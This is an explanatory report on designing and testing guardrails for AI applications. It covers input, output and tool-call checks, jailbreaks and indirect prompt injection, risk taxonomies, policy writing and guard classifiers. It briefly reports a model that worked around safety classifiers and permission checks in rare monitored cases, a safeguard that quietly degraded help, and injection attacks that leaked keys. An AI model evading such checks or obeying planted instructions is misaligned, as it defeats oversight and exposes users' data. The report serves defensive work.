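# Safety and security guardrails for AI systems: how they are designed and tested

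## What safety and security guardrails are

A guardrail is a check or limit around an AI model that can block, change or reroute an input, an output or an action. Developers build guardrails because a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write instructions for making a weapon. Companies also connect these models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, where a wrong action can cause damage. Safety guardrails act on harmful content, while security guardrails protect the system, its data and its tools from hostile input and dangerous actions.

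### Where a check can sit

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An application wraps the model in ordinary software that decides what text goes in and what happens to the text that comes out. In a bank's customer assistant, for example, the developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, that set out the assistant's job and manner. When a customer types a question, the software searches the bank's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the text, a step called retrieval. The model may then write a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something, such as look up a balance or send an email. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues until it has written an answer for the customer.

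All of this reaches the model as one run of text, with no reliable barrier between the developer's instructions and a sentence that a stranger planted in a document. Many of the security problems that guardrails address follow from this.

*Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, lists five places where a check can run. NVIDIA calls each check a rail. An input rail examines the customer's message before the model receives it. It can accept the message, refuse it or, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. A retrieval rail filters the passages that the search returns. A dialog rail steers the conversation from turn to turn. An execution rail inspects a tool call and its result, and an output rail inspects the answer before the customer sees it.

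Input and output rails are the most common guardrails, and each catches problems the other misses. A harmless-looking question can still lead to a harmful answer, which an input rail alone won't detect. Neither rail helps much when the danger is a tool call that moves money halfway through the exchange.

### Topical, safety and security guardrails

NVIDIA released its open-source toolkit for adding guardrails to AI chatbots on April 25, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). Cohen's *Right on Track*, the company's announcement, divided guardrails into three kinds, a division that others adopted. Topical guardrails keep an application on its subject, so that a customer service assistant does not answer questions about the weather. Safety guardrails keep its answers accurate and appropriate, for example by filtering out unwanted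 language. Security guardrails let the application connect only to outside programs known to be safe.

Topical guardrails block off-topic requests even when those requests are harmless, such as a question about the weather. They need separate treatment because an assistant can also do serious harm while staying on its subject.

The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) repeated NVIDIA's three kinds, though NVIDIA's own engineers had already sorted their rails differently. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) distinguished topical rails, which guide the dialogue, from execution rails, which run custom code and include the safety checks. The current documentation sorts rails by position instead. Because these schemes classify checks by purpose, mechanism or position, one check can have a place in all of them.

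Safety and security overlap most in jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak is a breach of security because the user defeats a control, and a failure of safety because the user does it to obtain harmful content. In the technical post that accompanied the launch, NVIDIA listed preventing people from hacking a system into giving inappropriate answers under safety. Someone who thinks first of the attacker would list it under security, and either choice seems reasonable.

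Prompt injection is a related problem in which hostile instructions override the developer's or the user's. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, a web page or a tool result. Rebedea and colleagues treated jailbreak and prompt injection as two names for one thing, as many writers did in 2023, but the difference matters in practice. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection. For example, a web page that an assistant reads for the user may contain instructions to send the user's files elsewhere. A check that reads only the user's messages cannot catch this, because the user typed nothing hostile.

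Other authors draw the boundary between safety and security differently. *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues, 2025) summarises a tutorial given at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). One set of slides from the tutorial, *LLM Safety Overview*, groups risks by the techniques that counter them. Safety risks include toxic content, social bias, leaks of private or copyrighted material, and false statements. Security risks include jailbreaks, prompt injection, and the use of a model to carry out attacks, such as by writing malicious code or a phishing campaign.

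A request for malicious code counts as a security matter in the tutorial, but would be a safety matter under a definition based on harmful content. The field also has no standard list of risks, according to the same slides. Readers comparing two products or sets of test results should therefore first check which definition of "safety" applies to each. As a working rule, this report uses "safety" for what content could do to people. It uses "security" for what hostile input or a dangerous action could do to the system, its data and its tools, and treats a jailbreak as involving both.

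### Checks outside the model and refusals trained into it

A chatbot with no outside checks will still decline many harmful requests, because its developer trained it to. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the preferred answers more likely. Rebedea and colleagues call these trained-in limits embedded rails, to distinguish them from the programmable rails that a developer places around the model.

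Trained refusals have several advantages. They add no computation when the model runs, according to *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025), whereas the dialogue process in the first version of NeMo Guardrails roughly tripled the time and cost of an ordinary reply. Training can also teach a model to explain why it will not help, or to answer the harmless part of a request, while a crude filter can only block the whole request. Trained refusals are also part of the model's weights, so they are included when the weights are copied.

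Defences trained into a model's weights are hard to change. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that updating them requires more training, and that work on one model does not carry over to the next. In that paper's test, unaided models withstood between 14.8% and 83.7% of adversarial prompts, depending on the model. More training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) adds that models trained this way still refuse too many legitimate requests.

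Developers can change an external check without changing the model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. Refusal training alone could not produce this difference, because the same weights would refuse the same requests from everyone unless the model itself judged who was asking.

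Developers can also change a guardrail within days, which is not realistic if they have to retrain a large model. When Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one of its safeguards quietly weakened the model's help with building advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that after users objected, the company undid this within 48 hours. It replaced the safeguard with one that visibly hands the request to a less capable model.

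A small external guardrail can also be retrained without retraining the main model. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that updates the guardrail product of Sangfor, a security company. According to its developers, the system added 14 of 15 new threat scenarios over two months without human engineers driving the work. The results suggest that a guardrail with 1.7 billion weights, tiny by current standards, can be updated for new attacks at a pace that would be very expensive for the main model.

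*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) makes a stronger argument for external checks on robots. Training changes the probability of a bad decision, but if the model still makes one, no separate mechanism stops the robot from acting on it. The argument applies equally to software that can delete files. External checks can also fail. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model had worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions.

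Some external checks also depend on the main model. A classifier is a model that scores text or behaviour for a given kind of harm, and some classifiers read the main model's internal representation of a text instead of the text itself. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that these classifiers can fail when the developer updates the main model, sometimes while still giving high confidence scores. Developers therefore have to update this type of classifier whenever they update the main model.

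Safety instructions in the system prompt fall between the two approaches. They are easy to edit, like an external check, but they work only as far as the model follows them. Anthropic found that such instructions improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests on the company's own website, so they are worth having. They are a poor last line of defence, though, because a successful jailbreak or prompt injection gets the model to disregard them.

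External guardrails are weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The input and output filters are separate programs on the developer's servers, so anyone who runs the weights on another machine can leave them out, and the developer can neither detect nor reverse this. Only trained refusals still offer protection, because they are part of the weights, but this protection is limited because the new owner can train them away. Most of what follows on external checks therefore assumes that one organisation controls access to the model and runs the checks itself.

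Where that holds, it makes sense to use both safety training and external checks. Rebedea and colleagues recommend this and report an early test of it. They took the prompts rated most harmful from a public red-teaming collection (red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to defeat a safeguard on the developer's behalf) and added an equal number of helpful requests. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, relying on its training alone, blocked 93% of the harmful prompts. With an input check and an output check added, the system blocked nearly 99% of them, but also 2% of the helpful requests. However, the test used a fixed set of prompts, none of which was written to get past these particular checks. Each check also worked by asking a well-trained language model a yes-or-no question, so the external checks depended on training too.

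### Acting before the harm

People in the field call guardrails proactive because they check an answer or action before it takes effect. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes the usual order for a chat. The software passes the user's message through the input rails, gets the model's response, and runs that response through the output rails before returning anything to the user. For a tool call, the check has to finish before the tool runs, because some actions may be impossible to reverse. A bank, for example, may never recover a transfer it has made.

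An analyst who reviews last week's logs may find a new method of attack, or a user who spread a dangerous project over thirty innocent-looking questions. A check limited to the current exchange could easily miss both. However, log review happens after the answers have already reached their readers. A proactive check acts earlier, but it makes the user wait, must rely on the information available at that moment, and immediately affects honest users when it is wrong.

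### Counting the errors

A guardrail can block harmless exchanges or allow harmful ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. Suppose a company has experts label 10,000 exchanges and compares the labels with its guardrail's decisions. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
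| All exchanges | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the guardrail lets through (10 out of 100, or 10%). The false block rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags (99 out of 9,900, or 1%). The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly (189 out of 10,000, or 1.89%).

At a false block rate of 1%, more than half of the flags in the table (99 of 189) fall on people who did nothing wrong. Harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small percentage of them produces many false flags.

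NeMo Guardrails blocked 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the helpful ones, so in a test set that is half harmful, about 98% of its blocks are correct. At the same rates, in the table's traffic, where 1% of exchanges are harmful, the system would flag 99 harmful exchanges and 198 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be mistakes.

In live use, the company can read only the flag rate directly from its records. To measure the miss rate and the false block rate, someone has to determine which exchanges were harmful, including among the thousands the guardrail let through. A low flag rate alone could therefore mean either that the service has few bad users or that the guardrail misses most harmful exchanges.

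## Choosing the failures to guard against and writing the policy

A developer must decide which exchanges are harmful before anyone can count a guardrail's errors. An instruction such as "make it safe" is too vague to settle this, so the developer needs a written policy precise enough that two people who read the same exchange reach the same verdict. Even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, as OpenAI noted when it released a set of safety policies for teenagers in March 2026.

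A hypothetical public AI assistant handles a million exchanges a day. It answers general questions, reads users' mail and sends messages on their behalf. Before building any guardrail, its developer has to work out what could go wrong, decide which failures matter most and write rules against them.

### Where failures come from

It makes sense to start with the source of a failure, because the source determines where a check has to look.

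Some failures start with a user who means no harm. A careless user might act on a wrong answer about medication. A vulnerable user might ask about suicide methods during a crisis, and a correct answer could endanger them. These users aren't trying to defeat a safeguard, so their requests are often easy to recognise. Responding well is harder because a bare refusal may leave someone in crisis without help. Warning signs can also build up slowly. The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* reports lawsuits against OpenAI from the families of young people who died after extended interactions with ChatGPT.

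A malicious user wants the harmful result and may disguise the request. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test from MLCommons, a non-profit that runs standard tests of AI systems. Half of the prompts imitate people who ask for harmful material outright, and half imitate people who know a little about AI safety and add a cover story, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

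A third party can cause a failure without talking to the assistant. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor reported such a weakness in Slack AI, an assistant for the workplace chat service Slack. Sobolik and George report in *LLM guardrails* that planted instructions caused the assistant to return secret access keys from private channels. The attacker did not need to belong to the organisation, because Slack AI also read uploaded files and the instructions could be in another user's file. The mail assistant is even more exposed, since anyone who knows a user's address can send text that the model will read.

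Finally, the system can fail with no attacker present. Suppose a user has two contacts called Anna, and the assistant sends a salary letter to the wrong one. A detector that looks for attacks will find nothing, because no text in the exchange is hostile. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) lists a model's own mistakes alongside prompt injection as common triggers of damaging actions.

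### The failure classes

The table below sorts the main failures into nine classes, with an example of each for the mail assistant. An ungrounded claim is a statement that the system's source material does not support.

| Class | Example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | |
| Dangerous instructions | A user obtains a method for making a weapon | Malicious user |
| Self-harm | A reply encourages a user in crisis to hurt themselves | Vulnerable user |
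| Abuse | The assistant drafts threats to a user's former partner | Malicious user |
| Privacy breaches | A reply reveals a private person's home address | Malicious user or system error |
| Ungrounded claims | A summary gives a deadline that appears in no message | System error |
| **Security** | | |
| Prompt injection | The assistant follows instructions hidden in an incoming message | Third party |
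| Data theft | The assistant forwards private mail to an outsider | Third party |
| Unsafe code | A script that the assistant wrote deletes the user's files | System error or malicious user |
| Excessive tool permissions | The assistant can delete mail, though its job does not require it | Developer |

One incident can fall into several of these classes. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that only needs to summarise incoming mail, but its developer chose a plugin that can also send mail. An attacker's message tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The incident involves prompt injection, data theft and an excessive permission. The permission is the easiest of the three to remove because the developer controls it completely.

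A developer could divide the classes much further, and one taxonomy cited in the tutorial slides *LLM Safety Overview* lists 314 risks. The slides advise separating two risks only if they need different countermeasures, because extra categories make a policy harder to maintain. Under that rule, self-harm and weapons instructions should be separate classes, because a user in crisis needs a supportive answer, while a request for weapons instructions should be refused. Requests about two kinds of poison can share a class if they call for the same refusal. The slides also recommend concentrating on concrete, present-day harms and basing definitions on the law where possible.

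### What two published lists cover

Developers rarely have to start from a blank page. For harmful content, AILuminate offers twelve hazard categories in three groups:

- Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards are intellectual property violations, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy violations.
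- Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice on health, money, law or elections. They cause harm in some applications but not in others, so a developer can leave them out where they don't apply.

Each category describes acceptable and unacceptable responses. A response about violent crime, for example, may describe the crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Several other categories use the same test, and a developer can apply it to new ones.

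The list leaves out several important failures, including bias and incorrect advice. A wrong medical answer passes if it carries a suitable disclaimer. The version 1.0 test covers one question and one answer at a time, which excludes harm that develops over a long conversation. It also does not cover expert attackers or what a system does with its tools. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes separate work on jailbreaks and on agents, which are systems that act through tools. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that their guidelines follow American cultural norms and did not go through public comment.

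The OWASP list starts from security. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026 (an LLM is a large language model). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning more functions, permissions or independence than the task needs
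4. Supply chain risks, such as a tampered model from an outside supplier
5. Data and model poisoning, in which someone corrupts what a model learns from
6. Unbounded consumption, in which uncontrolled use runs up costs or disrupts the service
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, such as a leak of the system prompt
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in the layer that searches documents for the model
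10. Improper output handling, in which other software accepts the model's output without adequate checks

The list has no entry for self-harm, hate, sexual exploitation or weapons instructions. It covers harmful content mainly as a possible result of prompt injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. A chatbot could therefore have sound defences against all ten risks and still explain to a user how to poison someone. The mail assistant's developer would also need OWASP's separate list for agents, first published in December 2025.

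Together the two lists touch on all nine classes in the table. AILuminate includes the content missing from OWASP's list but not ungrounded claims, which fall under OWASP's misinformation entry. Neither list has an entry for bias or for harm to a user that builds up over weeks of conversation, so a developer has to add these separately.

### Ranking the classes

Developers need more than a list of hazards to decide what to work on first. Ghosh and colleagues use definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. They state that they did not design their categories to assess the risk of actual harm, so each developer has to estimate that risk for a particular product.

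Likelihood is difficult to estimate even with good records. OWASP's 2026 list was the first to combine a vote among practitioners with data on real incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the method by the security company Invicti, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

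Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because they would also be low if attackers seldom tried it. Incident counts reflect how often attacks succeed against existing defences, whereas a developer deciding whether to build a defence needs to know what would happen without one.

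Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. Invicti suggests that many teams still assume a person will read a wrong answer and can question it. When the answer triggers a tool call instead, the system acts on the mistake. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and its rankings in the vote and the incident record were close, which makes it one of the better-supported priorities on the list.

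This example uses invented figures for the mail assistant. One exchange in 200, or 5,000 a day, contains a minor error in a summary. Another 50 a day involve a message with planted instructions that could expose a mailbox. In about 100 a day, users ask for details of biological or chemical weapons, nearly all out of curiosity, with perhaps one request a year from someone able to use the answer.

Ranking by frequency would put the summary errors first. Multiplying frequency by severity ranks the summary errors and the planted messages better, because the developer can estimate their frequency and severity from experience. It works badly for weapons, where the estimate of one a year could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. A sensible approach is to guard against any failure that could kill many people, however rare it seems, and to rank the rest by frequency times severity.

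The ranking also depends on what a person could do with the model's answer that they couldn't do without it. Ghosh and colleagues allow generic, high-level information unless the user shows malicious intent, because a search engine would supply it too. They do not allow a system to enable dangerous activity with information beyond common knowledge, even if the user seems harmless. Information can exceed common knowledge because it is obscure or secret, or because the system has assembled available facts into a plan of action, since the difficulty of assembling them may have stopped the user before.

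The help an assistant adds is usually easy to judge when a failure involves tools. An outsider without access to a mailbox, for example, can get nothing from it except through the assistant. For dangerous content, the added help depends on how skilled the user is and how capable the model is. A more capable model can turn the same public facts into a better plan, so developers should review the ranking whenever they change models.

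### Why dual-use requests are hardest

Dual-use information serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A method for growing a microbe can help a vaccine laboratory or someone making a weapon. An explanation of a software flaw lets an administrator repair it and an intruder exploit it. A reviewer can judge most abuse from the text alone, because a threat, for example, is harmful whoever asked for it. But in biology and cybersecurity, two users with opposite purposes can send the same request and need the same answer.

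Asking users about their purpose doesn't solve this, because an attacker can lie. Under AILuminate's guidelines, reviewers should assume benign intent when a case is truly ambiguous. That is reasonable for most content, but for a weapon that could kill thousands, one wrong assumption is far worse than many unnecessary refusals.

Users cannot use a cover story to change a limit set at common knowledge. However, this limit excludes the information experts usually need, such as microbiology beyond the level of a school textbook. The word "enable" does not help much either, because a detailed explanation of a software flaw enables both repair and attack.

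Biology and cybersecurity probably need different limits. In biology, the worst outcome is extreme and few members of the public need the most dangerous details, so a developer can refuse a fairly wide range of requests around them. In cybersecurity, many people need detailed information about attacks for ordinary work such as testing and repairing systems. A wide ban would block much of this work and leave defenders without help that attackers might find elsewhere. A narrower rule, such as one against helping someone break into a named system without permission, seems more practical, though the developer usually cannot verify permission.

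A company can avoid some of these compromises by checking who its users are, as Anthropic does when it relaxes safeguards for vetted users. The mail assistant is open to everyone, so its developer has to choose one limit for both the microbiologist and the attacker.

### Writing rules that people can test

A first draft of the policy might read, "The assistant should generally avoid dangerous biology." Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether this forbids answering a student's question about how viruses spread.

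OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, gives advice on writing a policy. gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard model (a classifier built from a language model) that reads a developer's policy together with the content it has to judge. OpenAI recommends that the policy have four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from acceptable content, and short examples close to the boundary on both sides. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". It also recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person and stating in the policy which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

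In OpenAI's early testing, gpt-oss-safeguard worked best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, roughly 300 to 450 English words, although it could give reasonable results with about 10,000 tokens. Putting several policies in one prompt slightly reduced accuracy. These figures apply to one model, but people also find long rules harder to apply. Clear rules matter even for a traditional classifier, because people need them to label its training examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that such a classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from those examples.

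Here is a first rule for the mail assistant, with the term "details" defined in the second sentence:

> Rule 1. The assistant must not provide details that would help someone make, obtain or release a biological or chemical weapon, whatever reason the user gives. "Details" means specific materials, quantities, steps or solutions to technical problems, including public facts that the assistant combines into a plan.

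| | Cases under Rule 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | A user asks how a vaccine works, what happened in a historical attack, or why two cleaning products are dangerous together | Answer |
| Forbidden | A user asks for production steps, or for ways around a supplier's safety checks | Refuse |
| Forbidden | A user asks the assistant to translate or summarise an attachment that contains production steps | Refuse to reproduce the steps |
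| Borderline | A student asks about a laboratory technique that works on both harmless and dangerous microbes | Explain the principle, leave out the details that would help with a weapon, and send the exchange to a reviewer |

Policy writers also need to decide how to treat fiction. AILuminate lets a character in a story say things the system could not say to a user directly. OpenAI's sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers is stricter and forbids narrative walkthroughs detailed enough to show how to do the activity. Rule 1 allows a villain to boast about a weapon but not to recite a working method, because readers could use the method even if it came from a fictional character.

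The second rule concerns actions:

> Rule 2. The assistant must not send content from the user's mailbox to anyone unless the user has asked for that content to go to that recipient. Instructions inside a message, an attachment or a web page do not count as a request from the user.

| | Cases under Rule 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | The user asks the assistant to forward a particular invoice to their accountant | Send |
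| Forbidden | An incoming message asks for copies of recent mail, and the user has not asked to send them | Do not send |
| Forbidden | The user names one contact, and the assistant selects another with the same first name | Do not send |
| Borderline | The user says "deal with this message", and the message asks for a document | Show the user the draft, the recipient and the document, and send only after they confirm |

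Rule 2 does not mention attackers, so it covers both a planted instruction and a mix-up between two Annas. To enforce it, software has to compare the planned message with what the user asked for, which is a different task from searching text for hostile wording. An assistant that only summarises mail would not need the rule, because the developer could apply OWASP's simplest remedy and remove its ability to send. This assistant has to send messages, so the developer needs the rule.

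The recipient matters because a content rule alone gives the wrong result here. AILuminate's privacy category treats a response as unacceptable if it contains sensitive, non-public information such as a bank account number. Applied literally, this standard would stop the assistant from finding a user's own account number in their mail. Rule 2 allows the assistant to find the number but forbids sending it to a stranger.

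The two rules can also conflict. If a user asks the assistant to write production steps for a weapon and mail them to a friend, Rule 2 does not prohibit this, because the user chose the content and the recipient. The policy therefore has to state that Rule 1 takes priority.

Before building a classifier, the developer can have two reviewers separately label a few hundred sample exchanges using the draft policy. The policy's wording probably needs work wherever they disagree. MLCommons had three people label each response in the data it used to tune its automatic judges and used the majority label, but Ghosh and colleagues still list clearer guidelines for these reviewers among the improvements they need. OpenAI suggests running a draft policy through the guard model to find definitions that are too broad.

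Small faults in wording have large effects at this scale. If Rule 1 mistakenly covers one harmless exchange in a thousand, it forbids about 1,000 harmless exchanges a day, ten for each of the 100 that really ask for weapons details. Even a perfect classifier would enforce that mistake, so the developer has to correct it in the policy. The developer decides separately how far short of the rule's limit a classifier should start flagging.

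## Training a classifier to enforce a content policy

To enforce a written policy, a developer needs a program that applies it to live exchanges. Rule 1 of the mail assistant's policy forbids details that would help with a biological or chemical weapon, so the program must distinguish a production method from a history lesson. The options, from simplest to most capable, are word and pattern rules, small text classifiers, guard models trained on fixed categories, and reasoning models that read the policy each time they judge an exchange. The more capable methods consider more context but usually cost more to run.

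### Word rules and small classifiers

A pattern rule flags any text that contains a listed word or matches a set format. It takes almost no time to run, and anyone can see why it flagged something. Pattern rules work well for things with a fixed form, such as payment card numbers or secret access keys, but poorly for Rule 1. A list of nerve agents would flag a student's question about a historical attack, and it would miss a user who describes the substance without naming it.

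A small text classifier learns from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to occur in harmful text, then scores each new text. Because it weighs many words together, it can score a mention of a nerve agent lower when the rest of the message is about a treaty. However, *Foundation Models as Guardrails* (Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, 2025) groups such classifiers with keyword lists. It describes both as fast and easy to interpret, but prone to missing context, rewording and new kinds of attack.

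A classifier is trained on labeled examples, so when the policy changes, someone has to relabel the affected examples and retrain the classifier. This takes longer than adding a word to a list, which takes a minute.

### Guard models with fixed categories

A guard model starts as a general language model, so it can handle varied wording and context before anyone trains it to classify. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, here conversations with safety labels. Meta's Llama Guard was an early guard model in 2023. Current examples include Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard.

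*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a classifier trained on 1.19 million examples. People labelled some of these, and language models wrote and labelled many others. Qwen3Guard sorts harmful content into categories such as violence, self-harm and personal information. It also labels every text safe, unsafe or controversial. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. An application can run the classifier in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

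Few examples came with a "controversial" label, so the team had to find more. In early experiments, doubling the share of safe training examples had made the model more lenient, so that it passed borderline cases it had previously flagged. The team therefore split the data in half and trained a strict model and a lenient one on each half. Each pair then judged the half it had not seen, and the team labelled an example controversial when the two models disagreed.

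The two modes show how much a guard's measured quality depends on the policy behind a test. An F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, is high only if a guard catches most harmful items and most of its flags are correct. On Aegis, a public test set, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On an OpenAI test set with more permissive labels, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A developer who chooses a guard by its published score may therefore just be choosing the one whose policy best matches the test.

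Fixed categories also may not match a developer's rules. Qwen3Guard's violence category covers both weapons instructions and depictions of violence, so it could flag the fictional villain's boast that Rule 1 allows. The mode switch can't separate such a boast from a working method. Separating them would take new labels and more training.

### Models that read the policy at run time

A policy-reading model such as gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this retraining. It reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. IBM's Granite Guardian offers both approaches, with built-in detectors for common risks and the option for users to write their own criterion in ordinary language. It can write out its reasoning in a thinking mode or return only the judgement. The thinking mode is slower and produces longer output, according to *GraniteGuardian*, documentation from the software company Mozilla.ai.

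| Guard | Input | Output | Size (billions of weights) | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | A user's message or a model's reply | Safe, controversial or unsafe; harm category; for replies, whether the model refused | 0.6, 4 or 8 | Switch modes, or relabel and retrain |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | A user's message or a model's reply | Safe or unsafe; harm category | 8 | Relabel and retrain |
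| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Text and a criterion, with source documents or a list of tools where needed | Whether the text meets the criterion | 8 | Rewrite the criterion |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Content and a written policy | The labels that the policy defines, with reasoning | About 20 or 120 | Rewrite the policy |

Rewriting a sentence of the policy is much quicker than retraining, but the developer still has to test the new wording, because a model can misapply even a clear rule. Running costs are also higher. If the mail assistant's developer checked both the input and the output of a million exchanges a day against a 500-token policy, the guard would process a billion tokens of policy text daily. Reusing the processed policy would avoid much of that work, but the guard would still have to reason about each exchange.

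A classifier needs evidence as well as text to enforce some rules. If a summary gives a deadline of Friday, for example, the classifier can check it only by comparing it with the original messages. Granite Guardian accepts source documents alongside the answer for this reason, and IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* says that it can match specialised detectors of unsupported answers. An earlier version, which Padhi and colleagues (2024) presented in *Granite Guardian*, had an AUC of 0.854 on tests of this task and 0.871 on tests of harmful content, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This check establishes only whether the sources support a claim, so a summary that repeats a wrong date from a colleague's message will pass.

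### How Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can also use a written policy to generate training examples for a dedicated classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to protect its Claude models against universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain.

The process starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The allowed list is much longer and covers household chemicals, school chemistry and common medicines. It also covers harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as fake identity documents, because this classifier targets only chemical weapons and other safeguards must handle those subjects.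 Some allowed entries, such as scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program, share words with forbidden ones. These entries probably help the classifier learn that "scaling up" and "release" are not harmful in themselves.

When Sharma and colleagues left out the training examples based on the allowed list, the classifiers became much worse at catching attacks, even though the training data still included a fixed set of ordinary harmless text. Without harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, a classifier gives too many innocent requests a high score. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking those requests, which lets more attacks through.

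Next, a language model writes requests for every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. Anthropic used a model that it had trained to be helpful but had not trained to refuse, because an ordinary Claude model would decline to write many of the harmful examples. Another model removed any refusals that still appeared in the data.

The team then created more examples by varying the form of the existing ones while keeping their meaning. It translated and paraphrased them, changed the system prompt around them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. It also added harmless requests and replies from outside contractors. For its first prototype, the team had a model generate further attacks, including some spread over several turns of a conversation.

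Two classifiers learn from this material. The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole input in a template with the question of whether it is harmful. It learns to predict the right answer as the next word. The output classifier has a harder task because users see a reply as the model produces it. *PGuard* (2026), an Alibaba paper on guards that read the main model's internal state, points out that a check that waits for the full reply cannot protect a user who has already read the harmful part.

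Anthropic's output classifier scores the reply after every token, which is a word or part of a word. The score estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, based on the text so far. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software stops the reply.

For a reply of *T* tokens, let *y* be 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *p*ₜ be the classifier's estimate after token *t*. Training minimises:

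> loss = λ × (next-token loss) + the sum, for *t* = 1 to *T*, of BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The next-token loss is the ordinary penalty for predicting text badly. Including it helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

The team had to choose how to calculate *p*ₜ from the classifier's raw scores, *s*₁ to *s*ₜ. In live use, one high score ends the reply, so the highest score so far is what matters. Training on that maximum alone was unstable, because only the highest-scoring token received a correction. The team blended the two:

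> *p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × *s*ₜ + ω × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0, so that every token gets its own correction, and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Suppose the raw scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. The third estimate is 0.3 at the start of training and 0.8 by the end. The later value matches actual use, where the reply would already have stopped.

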